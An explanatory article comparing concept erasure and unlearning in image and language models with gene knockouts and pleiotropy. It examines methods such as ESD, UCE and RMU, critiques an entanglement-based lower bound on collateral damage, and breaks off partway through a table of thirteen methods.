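# Side effects and compensation when concepts are removed from generative models

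## What it means to remove a gene or a concept

Concept erasure is the alteration of a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a living painter's style, a particular person's face or nudity. Work on language models with the same aim is called unlearning. Developers try to remove some body of knowledge, for example how to make a virus more transmissible, without harming the rest. They do this after training because filtering the data and training again is expensive and works imperfectly. Version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on images filtered to exclude explicit ones. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran a standard set of 4,703 test prompts on it, and a nudity detector still found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 for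 the earlier version 1.4.

Removing a concept after training harms abilities that nobody meant to change, and the concept often survives or comes back. Geneticists see similar problems when they delete genes. One gene often affects several traits (pleiotropy), and an organism can often compensate for a lost gene. This comparison suggests what to measure in a model and where to look, but no one has established it as a theory of neural networks.

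### Disabling a gene

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy into RNA. If the gene codes for a protein, the cell uses the RNA to build that protein, which carries out the gene's function. An organism's phenotype is its observable or measurable traits, from the colour of a petal to the layout of a fish's blood vessels. To learn what a gene does, geneticists disable it and compare the resulting phenotype with that of a normal organism.

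A knockout disables a gene, usually by altering its DNA. A knockdown reduces the amount of working RNA or protein made from the gene, usually without changing the DNA. One common technique is to inject a short synthetic strand that binds to the gene's RNA. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, collected cases in which knockouts and knockdowns of the same gene have different effects. Zebrafish develop severe blood vessel defects when experimenters knock down *egfl7*, a gene for a protein in the material around vessel cells. Most fish with a disabling mutation in that gene show no obvious defect, at least partly because related genes become more active. The effect therefore depends on how a gene is disrupted as well as on which gene it is. The method also matters when removing a concept from a generative model, since some methods change the network itself and others only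 interfere with it while it runs.

### How an image model draws from a prompt

A neural network's weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally for a particular input.

A text-to-image diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, an encoder compresses each image into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z$. The training program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent, more of it for a larger step number $t$, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step and the text prompt $c$:

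$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\theta$ stands for its weights. To draw a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats. A decoder turns the final latent into an image. At every step the network in fact runs twice, once with the prompt, which gives a prediction $\epsilon_c$, and once without it, which gives $\epsilon_0$. A rule known as classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference:

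$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + \alpha\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0), \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The bracket is the part of the prediction that comes from the prompt. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings of 50 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5.

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector $c_i$. Two weight matrices map that vector to a key, $k_i = W_k c_i$, and a value, $v_i = W_v c_i$. For each location in the unfinished image, the layer computes a query $q$, compares it with every key to get weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Roughly, the key for "horse" determines where the word affects the image, and the value determines what it adds there.

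Layers other than cross-attention also help generate an object. When Gandikota and colleagues mapped the contributions of different layers to two similar pictures of cars, the cross-attention layers contributed to the car only if the prompt contained the word "car". The self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to each other, contributed either way. A method that edits only cross-attention, where the prompt enters the model, therefore leaves much of what generates the object unchanged.

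This description fits Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its larger successor SDXL. Some newer models, including FLUX, process text and image together in attention and, as Wang and colleagues point out, have no separate cross-attention block. Methods that edit cross-attention blocks must be adapted to work on these models.

### How a language model builds its output

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text. For each token it carries a long vector, the residual stream, through a series of layers. In the account given in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of articles on the internal workings of neural networks, every layer reads from the stream by a linear projection and writes back by adding to it. With normalisation left out, one layer does this:

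$$x' = x + \sum_h a_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \sum_n g_n(x')\,w_n$$

The terms $a_h$ are the outputs of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The second sum runs over the neurons of the layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each neuron $n$ adds its own fixed vector $w_n$, scaled by its activation $g_n$. The 254-million-parameter models trained for *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) are small, but they have 16 layers, with 32 heads and 4,096 MLP neurons per layer.

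Because the stream is a running sum, an experimenter can delete one term without changing any earlier term. This is ablation, which means switching off or overwriting one internal part, and it is the operation on a model that looks most like a knockout. Later layers take the altered sum as input, so their own outputs can change in response.

### Training against the concept

Most ways of removing a concept come down to a bargain between two data sets. The forget set holds examples of what should go, and the retain set holds examples on which the model should perform as before. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, write the usual objective for language models as a weighted sum,

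$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

and methods differ mainly in what they put into the two terms and in which weights they allow to move.

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, the image method of Gandikota and colleagues, does without a retain term. Its starting point is the distribution of images that the edited model ought to have:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

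The original weights are $\theta^*$, and the target concept is $c$. An image becomes less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with $c$, and $\eta$ sets how steep the penalty is. With $p$ as shorthand for the original model's distribution, taking the logarithm, applying Bayes' rule and differentiating gives

$$(1+\eta)\,\nabla \log p(x) - \eta\,\nabla \log p(x\,|\,c)$$

In a diffusion model a noise prediction can stand in for each of these gradients, so the expression turns into a training target for the noise. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) has the resulting loss in full. With $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_0$ as before, and a star on the predictions of the original model, it is

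$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_c - \Big(\epsilon_0^* - \eta\,[\epsilon_c^* - \epsilon_0^*]\Big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

The term in the inner bracket is the one from classifier-free guidance with its sign reversed, which is why the method is called negative guidance. With $\eta = 1$, the new target is the old prediction reflected through the prediction for an empty prompt. Training needs no existing images, because the model being edited generates partly denoised images of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model makes two predictions for each image, one with the concept's name and one without it. These are combined into the target, and each update moves the edited model's prediction towards it. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 updates with one image in each.

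The choice of which weights to train matters as much as the loss. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains everything in the denoising network except them. Neither changes the text encoder or the image decoder. After ESD-x is applied to "Van Gogh", prompts that name him no longer produce his style, and other painters' styles are almost unchanged. ESD-u also removes traces of his style from those of many other painters. This wider effect is unwanted when the target is a painter's style, but developers want it when the target is nudity, since explicit pictures often come from prompts that never mention it. Because the loss has no retain term, only the choice of weights and the short training run limit the effect. The strength of the procedure also isn't standard. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes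 a comparison in which ESD-x gets 200 updates per concept at ten times the original learning rate, so two results under the name ESD may come from rather different procedures.

For language models the simplest counterpart is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the negative log-probability of the training text. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, take the same quantity for a passage $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that they want the model to lose,

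$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

and raise it, by stepping uphill where training stepped downhill. Nothing in the formula spares any weight or protects any other text. Nor does it have a natural end, because a log-probability can fall for ever, and a run that goes on too long wrecks the model. Jang and colleagues therefore count a passage as forgotten once the model completes it no better than an average passage it never saw in training, by two measures of verbatim recall.

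Later versions add the missing retain term. The one that Wybitul and colleagues use, weighted gradient ascent, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = \mathrm{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}_w(\text{forget})$$

where CE is the average next-token loss. The subscript $w$ marks a reweighting that multiplies each token's loss by a power of its current probability, so that the push falls hardest on what the model predicts most confidently and fades as the predictions fail. They also stop a run early, once the loss on biology text, their forget set, goes slightly above that of a model trained without any biology. Beyond that point, they argue, further increases are damage and no longer forgetting.

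### Editing attention weights in one calculation

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, replaces training with algebra. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, take the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ of the cross-attention layers and solve for new ones that send the target's text vector somewhere else. Let $E$ be the set of concepts to edit and $P$ the set to preserve. The new matrix $W$ minimises

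$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|_2^2$$

To erase the painter Kelly McKernan, they set the destination $v_i^*$ to what the old matrix produced for the word "art". To tone down nudity they use the output for an empty prompt. Both sums are quadratic in $W$, so setting the derivative to zero leaves a linear equation with the solution

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

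The calculation takes less than a minute and can handle many concepts at once. An earlier method, TIME, had only a general penalty on changing the matrix, which treats all concepts alike. The second sum in UCE improves on this by letting the editor list concepts to preserve, but concepts not on the list have no explicit protection. UCE remains in use. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* applies it with equal weight on erasing and preserving, plus a general penalty like TIME's.

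Only the two projections change, which alters how the model links McKernan's name to the style. The text encoder still produces the same vector for the name, and the layers that generate textures and contours keep their weights.

### Pushing activations off course

The reference method for removing hazardous knowledge from language models is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Its loss acts on the activations at one intermediate layer of the network, not on the model's answers.

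In the first version, which they called CUT, Li and colleagues derived a direction from pairs of prompts. They recorded the activations for "You are a novice at" some hazardous subject and subtracted those for "You are an expert at" the same subject. Training then pushed the activations on hazardous text along the difference, towards the novice. The version that other researchers took up is cruder. It draws one random unit vector $u$ at the start and keeps it. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss as

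$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\|h_\theta(x_F) - c\,u\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\|h_\theta(x_R) - h_{\text{frozen}}(x_R)\|_2^2$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer for a text $x$, $x_F$ comes from the forget set, $x_R$ from the retain set, and $c$ is a fixed scale. Hazardous text should produce the same meaningless vector whatever it is about. All other text should produce what it produced before.

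The layers after the chosen one then receive no useful information. Dang and colleagues show that if the steering succeeds for every token up to a small random error, the scores for the next token become randomly scattered, so the model has low confidence and gives wrong or nonsensical replies. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, and when they exceed the scale $c$, the forget loss fails to converge, which is why plain RMU works poorly in the middle and late parts of a network.

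Wybitul and colleagues note that the update changes only the MLP weights of the chosen layer and the two layers before it. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but they got better results with Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, because the model relearned the removed material from texts too close to the forget set.

### Intervening while the model runs

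The last family leaves the weights alone and alters activations during use. The plainest intervention is projection. If a unit vector $w$ marks the direction of a concept in the activations, then

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, w\rangle\, w$$

deletes whatever part of the activation $h$ lies along it. A multiplier between zero and one in front of the second term would weaken the concept without deleting it. To find $w$, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues collect prompts that differ in the concept, train a simple linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and take the classifier's weights as the direction. SAFREE, an image method in the comparison of Wang and colleagues, does something similar to the prompt: it projects the token vectors away from a subspace that belongs to the target.

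Projecting out a direction removes only what lies along it, so projecting out a badly chosen one removes almost nothing. In a high-dimensional space, almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues prove a bound showing that a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an overlap of less than 0.05 with a given concept direction about 99% of the time. They tested the effect of this by training models toward projected activations instead of RMU's random vector. For Zephyr-7B, an open language model, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell only from 54.4% to 50.2% when they projected out a random direction, but fell to 32.9% when they projected out a direction associated with truthfulness.

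A sparse autoencoder gives finer control. It is a small separate network that re-expresses an activation vector $x$ as a sum of many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, set out the formulas for a close relative, the transcoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

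ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes $\hat y$ match a layer's output, while a penalty on the size of $z$ keeps most features at zero. In a sparse autoencoder, $\hat y$ has to match the input $x$ instead. Each feature $i$ has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, so setting $z_i$ to zero removes that column's contribution and leaves the others unchanged. An operator who has found the features for a painter's style can therefore switch them off. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) covers a language-model variant that forces chosen features to a fixed value only under certain conditions.

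Since the autoencoder leaves the underlying model intact, anyone who has the files can detach it and recover the original. This matters little when a company serves the model from its own computers, but it is decisive when the weights are public. Kumar and colleagues address this with a hybrid method. They train a transcoder to imitate a layer that all text information must pass through to reach the image generator, switch off the target's features, and permanently replace the layer with the transcoder. Detaching the transcoder would leave the model without its text input. Someone with the files could still train a new replacement, so the change is permanent only against casual attempts to undo it.

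### Two numbers for every removal

Studies of removal report how completely the target was removed and how well everything else was preserved. The two results have to be read together, because a model that outputs only noise no longer produces the target but has also lost everything else.

For image models, Wang and colleagues generate about 200 pictures for each kind of prompt and let an automatic classifier label them from a list of 65 concepts. Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures, from prompts that name the target, in which the classifier does *not* see it:

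$$\mathrm{UA}(c) = 1 - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[\hat y(x) = c]$$

On labelled test images, the classifier recognised the five main targets 97% of the time and falsely detected one in 0.55% of cases, so its errors are small compared with the differences between methods. The measure's weakness is that it depends on the prompts. A model may draw no horse for "horse" but a good one for "a jockey at the racetrack", so Wang and colleagues count the target's appearances under such indirect prompts separately. They also score the survival of neighbouring concepts, such as donkey, separately from that of unrelated controls, because damage tends to be concentrated near the target and an average over all concepts would hide it.

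Removal from language models is usually measured with two multiple-choice tests. WMDP, the benchmark of Li and colleagues, has 4,157 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and MMLU covers general academic subjects. Both offer four answers per question, so guessing scores 25%. A successful removal lowers the WMDP score to about that level, but a score well below it would mean that the model can still tell which answer is right. With CUT, Zephyr-7B fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions and from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports accuracy on both tests.

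Comparisons between models also need to account for starting losses, which may differ. Wybitul and colleagues measure how much each model's loss on forget and retain text rises from its own starting point. They then compare the damage on retain text at an equal amount of forgetting.

### The correspondence, and when compensation could occur

A gene corresponds to a component of a model, and a trait to a behaviour. The rest follows from that pair, with reservations.

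| In genetics | In a model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Component: a head, a neuron, a direction in the activations | Genes have fairly definite boundaries; researchers choose where a component begins and ends |
| Phenotype, trait | Behaviour: what the model draws or answers | Behaviour depends on which prompts the tester tries |
| Knockout | Ablation of a component, or a lasting edit to weights | Most weight edits change many components slightly and destroy none |
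| Knockdown | Suppression while the model runs | Switching off a feature can be total; a knockdown is usually partial |

The analogy between removing a gene and removing a concept is weakest in what the experimenter chooses. A geneticist chooses a gene to disable and observes which traits change, whereas a developer erasing a concept chooses a behaviour and uses an algorithm to find weights that eliminate it. The concept "horse" in an image model is more like a trait than a gene, and it may not correspond to any single part of the model. Ablation experiments, which disable a chosen part, are therefore close to knockouts. Concept erasure is closer to breeding for the loss of a trait, with the retain set adding the requirement that other traits be preserved. Findings about knockouts apply most safely to ablations.

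In *On knowing a gene* (*Cell Systems*, 2024), Kwon, Pan and colleagues draw the parallel in the opposite direction, from language models to biology. Language models represent a word by the contexts in which it occurs, and they propose that biologists represent a gene's function in the same way, by its effects across many kinds of cell. They match word with gene, dictionary with genome and writer with cell. They also match the gene knockout with the cloze test, in which a reader has to fill in a missing word. However, a cloze test changes only the text, whereas ablation damages the model that reads it. Their proposal supports the idea that what genes and words do depends on context, but it is not evidence that models respond to damage as organisms do.

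Whether they do depends partly on when compensation occurs. In a model, it could occur at three points, each requiring a different kind of experiment.

Later layers may offset the loss of an earlier part within one forward pass (a single run of the network on one input). Researchers call this self-repair. It changes no weights and does not carry over to the next input. An image model runs its network dozens of times for one picture, and each run starts from the previous run's result, so the offset could also build up from step to step.

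Erasure training can lower the loss either by destroying the concept or by rerouting it so that the test prompts no longer reach it. Rerouting may do less harm to performance on the retain set. UCE solves one equation instead of searching for a weight change, but its solution also reroutes the concept. It maps the target's name to something else and leaves the weights of the layers beyond the two projections unchanged.

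A model that has lost a concept may regain it when someone later trains it for another purpose, even on data unrelated to the concept. In the closest biological parallel, which El-Brolosy and Stainier describe, yeast that has lost a gene may slowly accumulate mutations in other genes over generations that partly or fully restore the affected function. Regaining a concept is hardly an issue with a detachable autoencoder, because the model's weights never lost it.

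## Why removing one concept damages others

Geneticists have measured how common pleiotropy is by disabling thousands of genes one at a time and running the same tests on every mutant.

### How many traits one gene affects

The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium aims to knock out every protein-coding gene in the mouse. Its 21 institutes in 15 countries follow shared test protocols (*International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium Portal*, 2025). In *Pleiotropy data resource as a primer for investigating co-morbidities/multi-morbidities*, Muñoz-Fuentes, Haselimashhadi and colleagues (2021) analysed the 7,590 genes the consortium had covered by May 2021. For each gene, the consortium generally tests seven male and seven female mutants and takes about 153 measurements per mouse, from heart function to shinbone length. A trait counts as affected if mutants differ from normal mice at a significance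 level of 0.0001.

Of the 7,590 genes, 1,491 affected one trait and 4,862 were pleiotropic, meaning they affected two or more. The pleiotropic genes make up 64% of all the genes, and 77% of those with any detected effect, which is the figure Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues give. Of the pleiotropic genes, 4,157 affected at least two body systems, partly because some defects are counted under more than one system. A defect in white blood cells, for example, counts under both the blood and the immune system. *Large-scale mouse mutagenesis identifies novel genes affecting vertebral anatomy* (2026) reports that in the consortium's May 2023 data on 8,539 genes, the median gene affected only three traits and the most pleiotropic one affected 77.

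These counts probably understate the effects of the most important genes. For 24% of genes, mice with both copies disabled die before weaning, so the consortium runs its main tests for these genes on mice with one working copy. Those mice generally show fewer abnormalities.

Researchers can test yeast under far more conditions than mice. These tests show that deleting nearly any gene affects some trait, but most deletions leave most traits unchanged. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) collected 14,495 published screens of about 5,000 strains, each lacking one gene. Virtually every deletion had a strong effect in at least one screen, but the median deletion had one in only 0.6% of screens, and the highest rate was 31%. *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning* (2023) studied another yeast species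 and found that 3,492 of 3,506 mutants grew abnormally in at least one of 129 conditions.

Biologists have two models of how a single gene affects several traits. In modular pleiotropy, genes with similar functions affect a limited group of related traits. In universal pleiotropy, every gene affects every trait, if only slightly. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*, think that recent studies favour the modular model. Surveys can't easily rule out the universal model, because a strict significance threshold hides small effects. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* (2012) raises this objection to a yeast study that measured 253 shape traits and found that the median gene affected seven. Tests of edited generative models can also miss small effects. Someone who prompts an image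 model for ten concepts may miss slight damage to those ten, and cannot find damage to any others.

### When one effect causes another

Geneticists distinguish two mechanisms by which one gene can affect several traits, and counting the traits does not show which is responsible. In vertical pleiotropy, a gene affects one trait, and that trait affects another. For example, a gene variant that raises LDL cholesterol also raises the risk of heart disease, because the cholesterol itself does harm. *HOPS* (2019) points out that the two traits should then be related whichever variant is responsible. In horizontal pleiotropy, a gene affects two otherwise independent traits separately.

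Geiler-Samerotte, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping*, also call pleiotropy vertical when both traits depend on a shared factor. Their example is phenylketonuria, a disease in which the body cannot convert one amino acid, phenylalanine, into another, tyrosine. This single defect affects both the nervous system and skin colour. In a more extreme case, Turco and colleagues found that yeast mutants unable to make the amino acid tryptophan, or the compound from which yeast makes it, are sensitive to 1,138 different chemicals. They infer that these chemicals all interfere, directly or indirectly, with the cell's uptake or use of tryptophan, so the sensitivities may have a single cause.

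Some side effects come from the removal method itself. Yeast genes lie close together, so deleting one occasionally disrupts the DNA of the gene next to it (*From beer to breadboards*, 2024). The mutant then has a defect unrelated to the deleted gene's function.

To tell vertical from horizontal pleiotropy, Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues checked whether two traits vary together among genetically identical cells, which would show that the link exists without any genetic difference. They measured 167 features of cell shape in 374 yeast strains bred from two wild parents, with about 800 cells per strain. Most pairs of features were almost unrelated among identical cells, with a median correlation below 0.1. At least one stretch of DNA influenced both features in 75% of the pairs with a correlation above 0.2, compared with 36% of the other pairs, which suggests vertical pleiotropy. Horizontal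 pleiotropy was also common. Among pairs with a shared genetic influence, 43% correlated significantly more strongly between strains than among identical cells.

In concept erasure, this distinction determines whether a better method could avoid the damage. Suppose an image model draws donkeys using an internal state that it also needs for horses. Any method that destroys this state will harm donkeys, as in vertical pleiotropy. If one attention head instead serves horses and donkeys in separate ways, editing it resembles horizontal pleiotropy, and a method that erased horses elsewhere in the model could spare donkeys. A method may also change more than it needs to, like a deletion that cuts into the next gene.

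Two kinds of evidence help distinguish these cases. The first is how much the concepts overlap in the unedited model. This overlap plays roughly the same role as the correlation among identical cells, but the match is imperfect because two concepts can lie close together inside a model without either depending on the other. The second is whether different methods cause the same damage when they erase the target equally well. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence and argue that overlap limits every possible method.

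### Activation regions and the entanglement coefficient

Wang and colleagues pick one layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising network and one moment, step 25 of 50. For each prompt $p$ they record a single vector $\Phi(p)$, the layer's cross-attention output averaged over the image. The activation region $R_c$ of a concept $c$ is the set of all such vectors from prompts whose picture contains $c$. They enlarge each region to include every point within a distance $\rho$ of it, written $R_c^{(\rho)}$. For a target $u$, the entanglement coefficient is the share of the target's enlarged region that other concepts' enlarged regions also cover:

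$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c \neq u} R_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

A value of 0 means that the target shares nothing, and 1 means that other concepts cover its whole region.

Computing volumes in a space of so many dimensions is impractical, so $\kappa$ is estimated from samples. Each concept has 50 prompts, which are the same across concepts except for the concept word. Each target's neighbours are chosen from ten plausible candidates as those whose average vectors lie closest to the target's. The estimate, $\hat\kappa$, is the share of the target's samples that have a neighbour's sample within $\rho$, the median distance between two of the target's own samples.

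The estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. The number of neighbours does not explain the differences, since horse has seven and castle has six. Mare alone covers 78% of the horse samples, whereas each of castle's neighbours, such as fortress and palace, covers 5% to 12% of the castle samples. The ranking of the five concepts changes little with the layer or the denoising step, but the values can change a lot. For example, the estimate for castle is 0.27 at step 25 and 0.77 at step 10.

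Part of the damage measured for dog is successful erasure, because its neighbours are puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. Horse's neighbours similarly include mare, stallion, foal and pony. A model that can no longer draw any dog must lose labradors, whatever the geometry of its activations. But the classifier gives each picture only one label, so a labrador counts as a neighbour to preserve and not as a dog that survived. This overlap does not account for everything $\hat\kappa$ measures, because all of snake's neighbours are snakes and its $\hat\kappa$ is only 0.37.

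### A lower bound on collateral change

The theorem of Wang and colleagues relates overlap to the change that erasing a target causes in other concepts:

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt may still produce the target after the erasure. The collateral change, $\gamma$, is an upper limit on the average distance the edit moves the activation vectors of prompts for other concepts. $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, which means that if a vector moves by a distance $d$, the probability that a given concept appears in the picture changes by at most $Ld$.

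The proof assumes that, before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produces the target with probability 1. After the edit, the probability is at most $\varepsilon$, a fall of at least $1-\varepsilon$, so the vector must have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The proof also assumes that a share $\kappa$ of the other concepts' prompts lie in the overlap and that their vectors move at least as far. Averaging over all the other concepts' prompts gives the bound. If $\kappa$ is above zero, perfect erasure with no collateral change is impossible.

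Wang and colleagues test the bound on STEREO, the most aggressive method in their comparison. After a first round of erasure, STEREO searches for text vectors that still produce the target, then suppresses the whole subspace they span. With $\varepsilon$ near 0 and $L$ about 0.0035, the bound is $0.27/0.0035 \approx 77$ for castle and $0.89/0.0035 \approx 254$ for dog. In the measurements, neighbour prompts moved by an average of 75.9 for castle and 257.0 for dog.

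This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Wang and colleagues inferred $L$ from these same measurements. They solved the bound for $L$ at each of the five targets, which guarantees a match for any one target. The only real test is whether a single $L$ fits all five. For STEREO it nearly does, with values between 0.0032 and 0.0035, a spread of 7.8%. For four other methods the spread was between 24% and 57%.

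Even this result depends on combining $\hat\kappa$ values from the middle of the network with movements from a later layer, although the theorem requires both to come from the same layer. Wang and colleagues also estimated $\hat\kappa$ at the later layer, where it is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat. With those values, the same calculation gives an $L$ of about 0.0050 for castle and 0.0015 for cat, more than a threefold difference. The rank correlation between $\hat\kappa$ and STEREO's movements also falls from 0.90 to 0.60.

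A separate experiment estimated $L$ without any erasure, by rewording prompts and comparing the change in activations with the change in the pictures. It gave 0.174, about fifty times the value from the STEREO measurements. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to differences between local and global behaviour. But this experiment used the middle layer and vectors averaged over the image, whereas the STEREO measurements used the later layer without averaging. The two numbers are therefore in different units, which leaves no independent value of $L$ for checking the bound.

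| Target | $\hat\kappa$, middle layer | $\hat\kappa$, later layer | STEREO: movement of neighbours | STEREO: neighbours preserved (%) | ESD: movement of neighbours | ESD: neighbours preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 0.39 | 75.9 | 32.0 | 128.4 | 83.0 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 0.36 | 234.2 | 27.6 | 194.8 | 87.4 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 0.61 | 233.4 | 14.7 | 213.6 | 81.1 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 0.91 | 240.9 | 13.8 | 221.0 | 58.0 |
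| Dog | 0.89 | 0.76 | 257.0 | 1.8 | 235.4 | 93.5 |

The columns for ESD, the negative-guidance method, show another limit of the theorem. Preservation is the share of a neighbour's pictures that the classifier still recognises, relative to the original model. When the target was dog, ESD moved neighbour prompts almost as far as STEREO did, yet preservation was 93.5% for ESD and 1.8% for STEREO. For castle, STEREO moved neighbours less than ESD but did far more harm. ESD erased less thoroughly, removing dogs from 75% of pictures while STEREO removed them from all, but it still moved the neighbour prompts. A Lipschitz constant only limits how much a picture can change for a given movement, so a large movement may change the picture very little. The theorem therefore bounds movement inside the network, which is a poor guide to visible damage.

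### What the proof assumes about neighbours

Erasing horses does not by itself force donkey prompts to move, because a donkey prompt that never produces a horse already meets the erasure condition. Wang and colleagues instead assume that every prompt whose vector lies in the target's region, whichever concept it names, moves by at least some distance $\Delta$ in a successful edit. This assumption already includes the conclusion that neighbour prompts in the overlap must move.

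They then extend the assumption from the region itself to everything within $\rho$ of it, on the ground that movement should vary continuously. The Lipschitz condition supports less than this. A prompt at a distance $\rho$ from a horse prompt must produce a horse with a probability of at least $1 - L\rho$, so erasure forces it to move by at least

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L} - \rho$$

This bound can be zero or negative, and then the prompt need not move. If the two vectors coincide, $\rho$ drops out and the bound is the full distance again. But in that case the "donkey" prompt produces horses as often as the horse prompt does, so moving it is part of removing the target.

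The other difficulty is that $\kappa$ is the share of the *target's* region that other concepts cover, while the proof needs the share of *other concepts'* prompts that fall in the overlap. These can be very different. Horse has seven neighbours among the 64 other labels in the study's vocabulary. If every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap and no others did, the share would be 7/64, or 11%, compared with a $\hat\kappa$ of 81%. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the share is at least $\kappa$, and say this holds when each concept's activations are spread roughly evenly over its region. An even spread does not solve the problem, because the average still includes many concepts that have nothing to do with horses.

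Averaging over neighbours alone, as their experiments do, would make the assumption more plausible. But it would still require knowing how many of the neighbours' samples lie near a sample of the target, which $\hat\kappa$ does not measure. The same 50 samples per concept would be enough to calculate this number.

The assumption that erasing a concept moves related concepts more than unrelated ones may still be true of the methods people use. When Wang and colleagues erased horse with six methods that train the model's weights, prompts for pony, donkey and deer always moved more than prompts for castle and car. With TRUST, a method that trains only components linked to the target, the average movement was 15.8 for horse, 8.8 for the related concepts and 3.1 for the unrelated ones. STEREO moved the related concepts further than horse, which suggests that it suppresses much more than the target.

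SEOT is harder to explain this way. It adjusts the prompt's text vectors when the model is used, and Wang and colleagues left it out of the later-layer measurements because its effect there was too small to measure. Yet SEOT removed castles from 98% of pictures. If it also barely changed the representations of castle prompts at that layer, then erasing a concept does not require a large change there.

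The theorem applies only if an edit moves everything near the target and enough of the other concepts' prompts lie there, so it does not prove that every method must damage neighbouring concepts.

### Thirteen methods on the same targets

The comparison of methods does not depend on the proof. Wang and colleagues applied thirteen methods to the five targets in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erasure figures below are unlearning accuracy, in percent.

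| Method | How it works | Erasure (%) | Neighbours preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Solves for new attention matrices | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | Adjusts the prompt's text vectors during use | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| ESD | Trains with negative guidance | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| TRUST | Trains only components linked to the target | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| EDiff | Trains to balance erasing and preserving | 79.4 | 73.4 |
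| CPE | Trains small added gates and anchors other concepts | 99.6 | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Trains against prompts that recover the target | 98.5 | 71.5 |
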